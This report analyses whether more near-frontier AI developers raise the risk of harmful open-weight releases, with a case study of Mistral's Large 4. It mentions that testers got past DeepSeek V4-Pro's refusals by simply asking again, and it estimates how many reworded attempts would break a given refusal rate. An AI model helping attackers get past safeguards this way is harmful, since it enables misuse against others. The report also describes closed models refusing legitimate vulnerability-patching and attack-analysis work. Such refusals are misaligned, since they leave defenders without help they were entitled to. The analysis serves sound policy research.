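A newcomer can also be redundant because an existing publisher is already more willing to release. Suppose again that all errors are shared, so every developer has the same estimate of a release's value. The developers may still differ in their action thresholds. One might go ahead only if the estimate is above zero, while another accepts some expected harm to the world in return for profit or national prestige. The release happens if the estimate clears the lowest threshold in the group, so a newcomer changes the outcome only if its own threshold is lower than all the others.

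For the release with V* = −1, a group publishes 16% of the time if its lowest threshold is zero and 50% of the time if its lowest threshold is −1. Adding developers to the second group doesn't change the 50% rate unless one of them has a threshold below −1.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that some existing publishers are already very permissive. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in its tests, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that safeguards barely hindered the institute's tests of recent open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking a few more times.

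Z.ai published the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, even though it had recognised a danger in the model itself. The company had trained it to find software vulnerabilities and at first gave only selected security partners access to its most sensitive abilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It planned to hold back the weights for about two weeks of safety testing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days ahead of schedule, noze's *GLM-5.3* reports. A newcomer would have to be very bold to publish a model with this kind of capability that Z.ai would refuse to publish.

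People who worry about the growing number of developers can reply that the relevant newcomers are unusually permissive ones, not average ones. A single developer much more permissive than all the others can raise the risk sharply. In the example with fully shared errors, adding a first developer with a threshold of −1 raises the risk from 16% to 50%.

The reply also holds when errors are partly private. The ten developers whose errors are half shared together publish 54% of the time. An ordinary eleventh developer raises this to 56%, but one with a threshold of −1 raises it to 67%. A second developer with that threshold raises it to 74%. An existing permissive publisher therefore makes another one fully redundant only if the two also share all their errors.

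Whether a permissive latecomer matters depends on what the other developers would do. Suppose it would publish at a rate of 0.5 a month, five times the rate of each of the seven existing developers. If it reached the capability at the same time as they did, it would be the first to publish 42% of the time and would bring the release forward by about 18 days on average. If it got there six months later, it would bring the release forward by only a few hours on average, because one of the seven would almost certainly have published by then. But if none of the seven would ever publish that capability, the latecomer's release would be the only one, and the six-month lag would delay the harm but not prevent it.

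The reply is therefore strongest for the releases at issue here, which most developers would refuse. A willing newcomer adds little if an existing publisher with the same capability would go ahead anyway, but it alone makes the release happen if all the others would refuse. Z.ai's willingness to publish a strong hacking model is weak evidence about whether it would publish a model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus.

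A newcomer's model has to be compared with existing models one capability at a time. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested its practical knowledge of dangerous biology. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed about as well, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, so withholding gpt-oss would not have kept that level of ability out of circulation. Hacking was different in July 2026. In a joint American and British evaluation, Kimi K3 failed to run arbitrary code on any of 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models averaged 20 with their safeguards off. Publishing the weights of one of those closed models that month would have released an ability that Kimi K3 did not have.

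## The case that more developers make the world safer

Many executives and policy researchers argue that a new developer might add harmful releases but could also prevent other harms. Above all, it could help prevent a few companies and two governments from controlling a technology that everyone else relies on. In their view, a world with ten near-frontier developers could have more harmful releases than a world with two and still be safer.

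### The open-weights letter

The broadest public statement of this view is the open letter that NVIDIA and 24 other companies and groups published on 24 July 2026. The original signatories included Microsoft, Meta and Mistral (Constantin, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, 2026). The letter came a week after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 (Shepard, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, 2026), while politicians in Washington were talking about a crackdown on Chinese AI. Google and OpenAI signed within days, though both sell mostly closed models. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, not including Anthropic.

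The signatories argue that having only a handful of closed models creates "single points of failure", weakens competition and leaves outsiders unable to detect problems. They want lawmakers to widen access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and keep the frontier "plural" by avoiding premature restrictions. They also defend distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, as a legitimate technique. Distillation can increase the number of near-frontier developers because it lets companies with few chips catch up. Dario Amodei, in Anthropic's reply to the letter, estimated that industrial-scale distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier.

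Most of the signatories would profit if lawmakers agreed with them. NVIDIA sells chips to whoever trains or runs a model, so it gains from every additional model, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out. The heads of Microsoft and Palantir had already argued that open models would help their customers control costs, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026). Closed developers, by contrast, would gain most from a crackdown, as Constantin notes. The signatures of OpenAI and Google are therefore somewhat better evidence than NVIDIA's, although a company gives up very little by signing a letter.

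### Power in few hands

Some of the people who warn about concentrated AI power run the companies that benefit from it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in June 2026 that the public would not accept a few companies controlling AI and its benefits, according to IANS's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns against AI concentration* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman called AI monopolies "very bad" a month later, Hindustan Times reported. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told a summit in India that concentrated AI power threatens economic sovereignty and democracy, according to French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI's Arthur Mensch Warns Against AI Power Concentration*.

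Hrant Kostanyan leads AI governance at Reflection, which signed the letter. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), he cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that three providers handle about 88% of American enterprises' API use of large language models. The figure may leave out companies that run downloaded models on their own machines. Kostanyan compares such a market to a field planted with a single variety of corn, where one blight can destroy the whole crop. A flaw, an outage or a policy change at one provider would likewise affect every business built on its models.

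The American government could extend its June 2026 ban on foreign users of Anthropic's newest models to every other American developer, so competition among American companies does not protect foreigners from losing access. A single French or Korean supplier could keep a European hospital running if that happened. Fortune (2026) reports one executive's view that Europe and the Middle East are needed as counterweights for this reason, so that frontier AI does not belong to the United States and China alone.

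*Middle power AI agency*, a September 2026 article from the Washington think tank Brookings, makes the argument in the most detail. It recommends that Japan, South Korea and Europe build enough of their own capacity that no single supplier or government could halt their most important systems, and keep open-weight models as a fallback. The article also shows that this independence would be partial. Noetra, a Japanese consortium building models for robots and factories, plans to train them on about 27,500 NVIDIA chips, so the US government would still have leverage over its hardware.

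A Brookings article argues that middle powers should pool their largest training runs rather than each train a frontier model, because none can match the United States or China alone. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, also prefers partnerships to pursuing independence, which she considers unattainable. If five governments pooled their efforts, they might add one near-frontier developer instead of five. Much of the case for sovereignty is therefore compatible with a small number of developers.

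### Scrutiny and defence

Kostanyan complains that closed labs design their own tests, grade their own work and ask the public to trust the results. Outsiders who have a model's weights can repeat the tests. They can also defend themselves with a model that nobody else controls. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's staff used a Chinese open model to analyse the attack because leading closed models refused to do so.

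Amodei agrees with the letter that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control. He does not accept that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main counterexample is biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even at the pace of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid vaccines. Defenders are better placed in software, where they can sometimes fix a flaw and distribute the repair within days.

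The argument that latecomers change little also applies to these benefits. Defenders and researchers need at least one good open model, and a second of similar ability helps them much less. A second model may still be valuable as a backup in case the other publishers close theirs, or to a buyer who distrusts the existing ones. Brookings expects some regulators and insurers to reject a Chinese system in a power grid or a hospital, whatever its price.

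### What history says about acting alone

This case also has a philosophical version, which is that if people had always deferred to their peers, they might have prevented a great deal of progress. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection to their own principle of conformity, conceding that "it is not at all clear" from history that following it would have made the world better. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access presumably thought that leaking them was wrong. If Ellsberg had followed the result of an imagined vote among those people, he would have kept quiet.

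The online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession. Its examples of mavericks include Galileo; Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who campaigned for handwashing; and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a false warning of an American missile attack in 1983. The essayist argues that mavericks already face punishment, lost funding and pressure from friends, as well as the difficulty of finding a better way to do things. A general rule of conformity, in the essayist's view, would add another obstacle. Where special caution is warranted, as with weapons technology, the essayist thinks that people already understand the danger and that well-meaning individuals acting alone are a minor part of it.

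Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who did damage, especially if the successes were rarer but more spectacular. They add that the result of an imagined vote depends on who takes part, and that many members of the public might have voted for Ellsberg's leak. In their view, the curse could still be real even if acting alone has done more good than harm, because past societies may have been so deferential to authority that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. They suspect that this deference has weakened in science since the Enlightenment, because scientists now win prizes for being original and first.

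The essay's examples are also imperfect analogies for a model release. Petrov prevented a step that might have led to nuclear war, so his example supports giving individuals the power to stop something dangerous. Semmelweis could have abandoned handwashing if it had failed. One commenter on the essay objects that the curse assumes a common goal, which Galileo and Ellsberg did not share with their opponents. Another thinks acting alone was mostly good in the past but may stop being so once a single invention can do permanent, worldwide damage.

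Some cases are hard to judge. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off an enormously powerful chain reaction, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which, by Bostrom and colleagues' account, started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Whether his disclosure did more good than harm is still open to dispute, and a historical test of the principle would require judging many such cases.

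### What too few deciders would miss

The formula behind the unilateralist's curse also shows that the world misses more beneficial releases when fewer developers can act. If a release has a true value of +0.5, a developer withholds it only after underestimating its value by more than 0.5, so a lone developer publishes 69% of the time. The chance that all five developers in a group withhold it is 0.31⁵, or about 0.3%, so at least one publishes 99.7% of the time.

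The table compares this release with an equally harmful one under four ways of deciding, assuming independent errors.

| Who decides | Release worth +0.5 | Release worth −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | 69% | 31% |
| Any one of five | 99.7% | 84% |
| A majority of five | 83% | 17% |
| All five must agree | 16% | 0.3% |

Going from one developer to five raises the chance of the good release by 31 percentage points and the chance of the harmful one by 53. If every release were worth either +0.5 or −0.5, five developers acting separately would do better than one only if more than about 64% of releases were good. At values of +1 and −1 the figure rises to 73%, because a lone developer already recognises most of the good releases and the other four mainly add mistakes. The dispute over history is partly about what share of contested innovations turn out well, and someone who thinks nearly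 all of them do should welcome more developers.

A majority vote is better than a lone decision for both releases in the table. It also does better than five separate decisions unless about 80% of the releases are good. Involving more people in a decision can therefore help even when letting each of them act alone does not.

These figures assume that developers publish whenever a release looks good to them. Suppose instead that fear of punishment or lawsuits stops each developer from publishing unless its estimate is above 1. A lone developer then publishes the good release 31% of the time and the harmful one 7% of the time. With five developers, the figures are 84% and 29%. The chance of publication rises by 53 percentage points for the good release and 22 for the harmful one, so adding developers helps even if good and harmful releases are equally common. This illustrates Bostrom and colleagues'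 point about deferential societies. It applies to AI only if developers are too timid about releasing models, and many of them earn money by releasing early.

### Sharing control without publishing weights

One objection is that most of these benefits don't require anyone to publish weights. A closed French model can compete with closed American ones on price. A government can run a model in its own data centres under a private licence, or share one through a joint laboratory. Independent testers can examine weights under a confidentiality agreement, and a developer can give known security teams a version with fewer restrictions.

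The best answer is that private arrangements still leave someone able to cut off access. A Kenyan hospital would be no more secure if the French government held that power instead of the American one. Most countries will never have a near-frontier developer, so published weights may be the only advanced AI that nobody can take away from them. Mensch made a related case in India, saying that AI should be a tool for "empowerment, not dominance", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Mistral’s Mensch Pitches Open-Source AI as Key to Digital Sovereignty*. Mistral sells an alternative to closed models, but The Next Web's *Mistral CEO warns closed AI models give providers ‘immense leverage’* remarks that this does not make his argument wrong.

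Closed developers can also concentrate power without outsiders seeing it. Amodei thinks the most dangerous model may be one a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security ministry. More closed national projects could make such secrecy more common.

This answer justifies publishing many models, but it does not justify releasing every capability. A hospital that needs dependable AI does not need a model that can help someone make a virus more dangerous. Amodei himself calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. A country can therefore get most of the protection it wants from open models that few developers would refuse to publish, and the unilateralist's curse does not matter for those releases.

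### Benefits that can wait

A developer can publish later but can't undo publication, so it has a reason to wait when in doubt, provided it learns something in the meantime. If it only repeats its assessment each year with a fresh random error and publishes after the first favourable result, five annual reviews are as likely to lead to release as one review by each of five developers. The harmful release in the table would then go ahead 84% of the time.

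Suppose instead that a year of monitored use halves the typical error. A lone developer would then publish the good release 84% of the time and the harmful one 16% of the time. Even if the delay destroys a fifth of the good release's value, its average benefit falls only from 0.35 to 0.34. The average harm from the harmful release falls from 0.15 to 0.08.

Supporters of more developers can answer that some benefits are lost if they come too late, as when a company under attack needs its tools that day. Brookings warns that switching away from foreign AI will become more expensive as data accumulates in proprietary systems and workers learn to use them. Concentrated power may itself be irreversible. Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will use AI to gain "permanent military superiority", and no later release could make up for that. He concludes that the United States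 should keep powerful chips out of China. Someone who also fears American dominance could use the same reasoning to support independent developers in several countries.

This is a good reason to start building capacity early, but it does little to justify hurrying any particular release. Noetra plans its first broad model for around fiscal year 2028 and its robotics model for around 2030. The EU does not expect its first large AI data centres ("gigafactories") to operate before mid-2028. A country that spends years building an independent developer has time for several weeks of testing before that developer publishes a model it can't recall.

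## How many developers could act alone

The unilateralist's curse is much stronger with ten developers than with two, so how much it matters in practice depends on how many organisations can train a powerful model and decide for themselves what to do with it. Governments outside the United States and China have started nearly two hundred AI projects since 2023, but very few could produce such an organisation.

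### Government projects

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks these efforts in its Sovereign AI Index. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a project qualifies if it has government backing, an explicit tie to national strategic interests and substantial public investment in domestic computing power, models or data. The index contained one project in January 2023. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports 184 projects by mid-2026, in 67 countries and the European Union. Governments started 51 of them in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026.

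Most of the projects (59%) provide computing infrastructure such as data centres, while 32% are models and 9% are datasets. Their scale varies widely. Abu Dhabi's government cloud has more than 4,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips and a budget of $3.54 billion. Poland's Helios supercomputer has 464 NVIDIA accelerators available to researchers. A University of Cape Town project with a grant of about $4.2 million also counts as one entry.

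The money is more concentrated than the projects. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed government investment, and the ten largest spenders account for roughly 90%. These totals combine money already spent with plans only announced, so they are a better measure of governments' ambition than of their capacity. Two in five of the countries have just one project.

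### Adapted and from-scratch models

A government that wants its own model can adapt a published base model or train one from scratch. The choice affects how much its release decisions matter. Anyone with enough hardware can now download Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, train it further on a national language and have a model about three months behind the frontier. Publishing the result would add little to what Moonshot has already published, unless the extra training gave the model a dangerous new ability. A developer that trains from scratch can produce a model with abilities that no published model has, and can continue even if the suppliers of base models stop publishing new ones.

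CNAS counts 21 from-scratch projects in June 2026, more than double the number at the end of 2024. It also says from-scratch work makes up about 40% of all model projects, which does not quite agree with that count. The index contains roughly 63 model projects, so 21 would be a third of them, and 40% would be about 25.

A breakdown by one of the index's creators suggests where the mismatch comes from. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) reports that the index had 50 model projects in January 2026. Seventeen were built from scratch, 19 used an existing base, 4 did both and 10 did not disclose their approach. The 17 and the 4 add up to 21, or 42% of 50, so both published figures fit the January data. CNAS may have since updated the total without updating one of them. Alternatively, the 40% may exclude projects that don't disclose their approach. The true number in mid-2026 was probably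 between 21 and 25.

CNAS finds that the number of models trained from scratch has roughly doubled each year. At that rate, there would be 40 to 50 by mid-2027 and 80 to 100 by mid-2028. But about two-thirds of the current models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, which leaves seven or eight with at least that many. For comparison, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

A model's size is only a rough guide to its ability. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison noted that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, scored one point below Z.ai's GLM-5.2, with 753 billion, on a widely used index. CNAS nonetheless places every sovereign model trained from scratch far behind the frontier, though it doesn't say by how many months. Many of these models serve purposes for which the gap hardly matters. For example, the Swiss canton of Ticino adapted the national model, Apertus, to translate confidential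 documents and found it did this better than one of Meta's models.

### Developers outside the index

CNAS's definition excludes any company that builds models without substantial public investment, however capable the company is. The most important example is Mistral, which is arguably more independent than most projects in the index. CNAS also cannot count projects that governments keep secret.

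A developer's nationality is not always clear either. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as British because it is headquartered in London. By that definition, Britain already has a developer at the frontier. But Google owns DeepMind, so an American company makes the final decision to release a model, and the counts below list DeepMind as American.

Mistral's Large 4 was the best model from outside the United States and China in independent tests, according to *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026). On 9 October it scored 38 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Any Canadian, Korean or Japanese model that Artificial Analysis had tested by then scored lower. Two weeks later, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58, according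 to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026).

Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of its index on 27 October. Mistral Large 4's score has dropped to 26 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*, although the model did not get worse. Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an article by AI agents, reports that 60% of the new version's tests are private or have secret answers. Twelve models with published or promised weights lost 12 to 16 points, while Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, so scores from the two versions can't be compared.

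### From scores to months

A lag in months is easier to interpret than a score. Raschka used a different scale, the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis designed to compare models released years apart. Raschka measured each open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. The model had not changed, but a lag grows by a day every day until the developer releases a better model.

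Raschka gives no figure for Mistral, but a comparison with Moonshot's Kimi K3 gives a minimum lag. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in the summer of 2026, so closed models had reached its level by the spring. Mistral's Large 4 ranked below Kimi K3 in October, so it was at least six months behind by early December, assuming the two indexes rank the models in the same order. It could still be more than a year behind, since Mistral was almost 18 months behind on Epoch's index in February, before Large 4.

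For other developers, a model's age is the minimum time by which it trails the frontier. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, so a Korean or Emirati model was already behind when it was released and has fallen further behind since. The table gives this minimum for three of these developers, with the two leading open models for comparison.

| Developer | Model | Released | Lag on 3 December 2026 |
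|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 93 days |
| Amazon (United States) | Ergo | December 2026 | 177 days |
| Mistral (France) | Large 4 | October 2026 | at least 6 months |
| SK Telecom and partners (South Korea) | A.X K1 | December 2025 | at least 11 months |
| Swiss public consortium | Apertus | 2025 | at least 11 months |
| MBZUAI and G42 (United Arab Emirates) | K2-Think | September 2025 | at least 14 months |

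Only the first two lags were measured. The others are minimums for the models named, and a developer that has since released a better model will be closer to the frontier. A university and a technology group in Abu Dhabi built K2-Think by adapting Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

### How reliable the lags are

Other measures give somewhat longer lags for the best open models than Raschka's three months. Epoch AI's index shows them four months behind on average since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks that open and closed models can complete.

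The gap is wider in hacking, one of the abilities that matter most to whether a release is dangerous. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's index of cyber skills in October. Britain's AISI had measured a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

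All of these figures may make open models look stronger than they are. Epoch AI warns that developers of open models seem to optimise more aggressively for well-known tests. The online analysis *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten on private ones. The drop in open models' scores on the new Intelligence Index fits this pattern. A developer such as Mistral, which publishes its weights, could therefore be several months further behind than public tests suggest.

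The comparison also leaves out models that companies have built but not released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If they did, these numbers understate the lag behind the leaders' internal models, though not the lag behind publicly available ones.

### What keeps the number small

Chips are the most visible limit. About 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). All other countries share the remaining 18%, and much of that runs existing models for customers instead of training new ones.

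The number of chips needed to train a good model is large but attainable. SK Telecom and its partners trained A.X K1 for about 73 days, starting with 1,024 NVIDIA H200 chips and ending with 1,536. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reports that Mistral used 3,800 newer Grace Blackwell chips for Large 4. Several governments could afford a cluster of that size, but a developer has to buy more every year to stay close to the frontier. The computing capacity added worldwide each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, so if a developer's purchases stay level, its share of new capacity falls by 60% in a year.

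Most of these chips come from American companies. NVIDIA supplies 45% of the infrastructure projects in the index, and CNAS finds it hard to imagine any sovereign computing project outside China being fully independent of American technology in the near term. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those include an American one. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August 2026, but that figure overstates how independent the projects are. CNAS lists only Korean partners for A.X K1, including the chip designer Rebellions, yet the model was trained on NVIDIA hardware.

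Washington could therefore slow new developers, and limit how many reach the frontier, by refusing to sell them the next generation of chips. It would have much less power over what a developer does with a finished model. Mistral trained Large 4 in its own European data centres, and an export ban would not remove those machines.

The need for capital and talent further limits the number of developers. Few countries outside the ten largest spenders have disclosed investment of more than a few hundred million dollars. CNAS judges that only a handful of countries have the computing power, data, talent and capital to develop a competitive frontier model. The think tank CEPA describes both Mistral and Soofi, a German model from the Fraunhofer research organisation, as mid-tier at best.

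### What could raise it

Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper over time, as Qwen 3.8 illustrates. This helps newcomers reach a fixed level of ability, but it doesn't necessarily help them stay within a fixed lag of the leaders, who benefit from the same savings and have more to spend. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose from 154 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 a year later. Epoch puts the longer trend at 14 points a year. A developer that improved by 14 points over that year would have fallen another six points behind, or about five months at the trend's pace.

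Distillation can narrow the gap faster, but how long it will remain possible is uncertain. Winter-Levy and co-authors describe one possible future in which the leading laboratories learn to block distillation and protect their methods, and the gap between American and Chinese systems grows rapidly. The number of near-frontier developers would then fall. A middle power could still distil from open models, but it would lag the frontier by as much as those models do, plus the time its own training takes.

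A pooled project might add one near-frontier developer, and separate national programmes could add more. Chavez lists Japan, India, Germany and South Korea as countries trying to build frontier models from scratch. But many programmes are still acquiring hardware. Infrastructure made up 80% of new projects in the first half of 2026, up from 62% in the previous six months. Neither Noetra nor the EU's gigafactories are likely to add a near-frontier developer before 2028.

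If more publishers close their base models, governments that would have adapted one could also decide to train their own from scratch. New independent developers would then appear when fewer open models are available, so their releases would be least redundant. Chavez points out that Meta kept its Muse Spark model closed at first, after safety reviews, and that Alibaba has hinted that it may do something similar.

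In June 2026, some officials told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that China and Japan, with much cheaper models, had come closer to the American leaders than intelligence agencies had expected. The evidence for China is strong, but the claim about Japan is hard to reconcile with October's tests, in which no Japanese model beat Large 4. Japan could have a stronger system that outsiders haven't tested.

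Forecasts based on a shrinking gap deserve some caution. Dborin, in *Prediction*, compared open and closed models on the Intelligence Index and forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka still measured a gap of 93 days.

### A count at three cut-offs

The table gives estimates of how many developers were within 6, 12 and 24 months of the frontier in early December 2026. For each cut-off, the second column lists a model that was at the frontier around that date, and a developer qualifies if it can match that model. Adapted models count only if the developer's own training accounts for much of their ability.

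| Cut-off | Model to match | United States and China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | at least 5 | 0 |
| 12 months | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | at least 8 | 0 or 1 |
| 24 months | OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) | at least 10 | about 5 to 15 |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot and Amazon meet the six-month cut-off. Amazon barely does and will miss it from about 9 December unless it releases a better model or the frontier is measured differently. Moonshot might also miss it on private tests. The zero for other countries is the most secure number in the table, since Mistral has the shortest lag of any developer in those countries, and even its minimum lag is about six months.

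Near-frontier developers are those within the 12-month cut-off, which adds Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and probably Xiaomi. Outside the United States and China, only Mistral might qualify, and it is a borderline case. If it counts as the ninth developer, and all nine have equivalent models and independent errors, the chance that at least one makes the harmful release with V* = −1 rises from 75% to 79%. Five more after that would raise it to 91%. So far, middle powers have added at most one developer to this group, and any larger effect on the risk depends on programmes that have not yet produced a near-frontier model.

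The 24-month figure is little more than an informed guess. Mistral almost certainly qualifies, and the most likely others are the seven or eight larger from-scratch projects and companies such as Canada's Cohere. Some of those projects may be too weak to count, and a smaller model may be good enough. This group will probably grow fastest, but its weakest developers have models only about as capable as the one DeepSeek released for anyone to download in January 2025.

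## What Mistral has released and why

Mistral is the only developer outside the United States and China that might count as near-frontier, so its releases are the best available evidence of how a newcomer behaves once it has a strong model. It has published the weights of some of its flagship models and kept others closed.

### Open, closed and open again

Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both formerly of Meta, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Nolan recounts that the company published the weights of its first model, Mistral 7B, later that year. But in February 2024 it offered its first flagship, Mistral Large, only as a service. The summary *Mistral Large* describes the model as second only to GPT-4 at launch among models available through an API.

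Large 2 followed in July 2024. This time Mistral published the weights, but its licence allowed only research and non-commercial use. Businesses could use the model through the paid API, as Willison explained in *Mistral Large 2*. Large 3, released in December 2025, has 675 billion parameters. According to Mistral's page for the model, it came under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use.

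The smaller models followed no steady trend either. Mistral published the weights of Medium 3.5, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. But a post carried by the cryptocurrency exchange OKX describes an earlier reasoning model, Magistral Medium 1.2, as proprietary.

The Large 2 licence suggests that Mistral restricted the model's use for commercial reasons. The licence stopped companies from running the model for profit without paying Mistral, but it did little for safety, because anyone could download the weights and a criminal would have ignored the terms.

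Mistral was also most closed when its flagship ranked highest. Four flagships are too few to establish a pattern, but a company that publishes weights to compete with stronger rivals might stop if it caught up.

Mistral now says it releases open weights so that companies and governments can own and modify their AI. It argues that open weights matter most in cybersecurity, where a closed model may refuse legitimate work or become unavailable during an attack. According to Mistral, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero on a test of reproducing and patching software flaws because they refuse the task. The Hugging Face staff who turned to a Chinese open model in July had first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. Mistral also earns money by hosting and customising its models, so a popular open model brings it business.

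### Twenty-three days from preview to weights

Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026. The model has about one trillion parameters, of which it uses roughly 50 billion at a time, and it accepts text and images. Mistral's Pierre Stock told Nolan that the company had trained it on a 10-megawatt cluster in France, "a fraction of what all the competitors use".

Anyone could try the preview through Mistral's service. Cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities got the same model with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities" so that they could test it for weaknesses. Only this less restricted version was limited to select partners, although Nolan describes the whole preview as limited to them.

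Mistral published the weights on 29 October. For the 23 days before that, it controlled every copy and could have withdrawn the model. On the first of those days, it announced that the weights would come out by the end of the month. It could still have postponed them if the testers had found something alarming, but it would have broken a public promise. *Superintelligence Strategy* warned against this kind of advance commitment.

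Mistral also kept training the model while outsiders tested it. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, gets feedback and learns to favour the approaches that work. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line programming tasks, rose from 28% to 41%. The published weights therefore belong to a more capable model than the one testers received on 6 October. Mistral may have given testers newer versions along the way, but they had less than the full 23 days to test the final one.

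The extra training put Large 4 level with the best open models at coding. It scored one percentage point higher than Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on Terminal-Bench and tied with it on Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index, while using 47% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models process). Anthropic's closed Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench.

The evidence for better hacking skills is weaker. Mistral reports "massive improvements" in defensive cybersecurity since the preview. Yet on CyberGym-E2E, which tests whether a model can find, reproduce and patch real flaws, it reported 82% for the preview and 79% for the final model. The 79% figure is from Stanciuc (2026), *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Artificial Analysis' version of the test has 131 tasks, so each score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The drop could easily be chance,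 but the two scores don't suggest a large gain.

Outsiders learned little about what the testers found. Stanciuc notes that Mistral describes its early testers only as governments and enterprises. Mistral does name the American consultancy Booz Allen, which found that Large 4 matched other leading cyber models at detecting vulnerabilities in source code. This outside evaluation shows how useful the model is to a defender, but not how much it would help an attacker. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) remarks that opening the weights reveals little about the model's strengths and flaws.

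The French security company Orange Cyberdefense's plan to test Large 4 in depth became public the day after Mistral released the weights. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral AI ouvre à Orange Cyberdefense l'accès anticipé à une version spécialisée* (2026), Mistral is giving the company early access to a variant tuned for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Mistral can choose who gets this variant, but anyone with enough hardware can try to make a similar one from the published weights.

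### What a 96.6% refusal rate measures

Mistral published Large 4's refusal rate for malicious hacking requests alongside the weights. It measured an average of 96.6% on the cyber-related prompts from three existing test sets (JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm), up from 95% for the preview. Mistral also measured rates of 94% for Moonshot's Kimi K3, 87% for GLM-5.3, 84% for Google's Gemma 4 and 51% for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

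A 96.6% refusal rate means the model complied with about one malicious request in 29, so even on a hosted service a persistent attacker might get through. If each rewording of a request had an independent 3.4% chance of success, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts. At Kimi K3's rate, that would take 11 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one wording will often refuse the next, and the provider could block someone who keeps trying. But a skilled attacker also picks better wordings than a standard test does.

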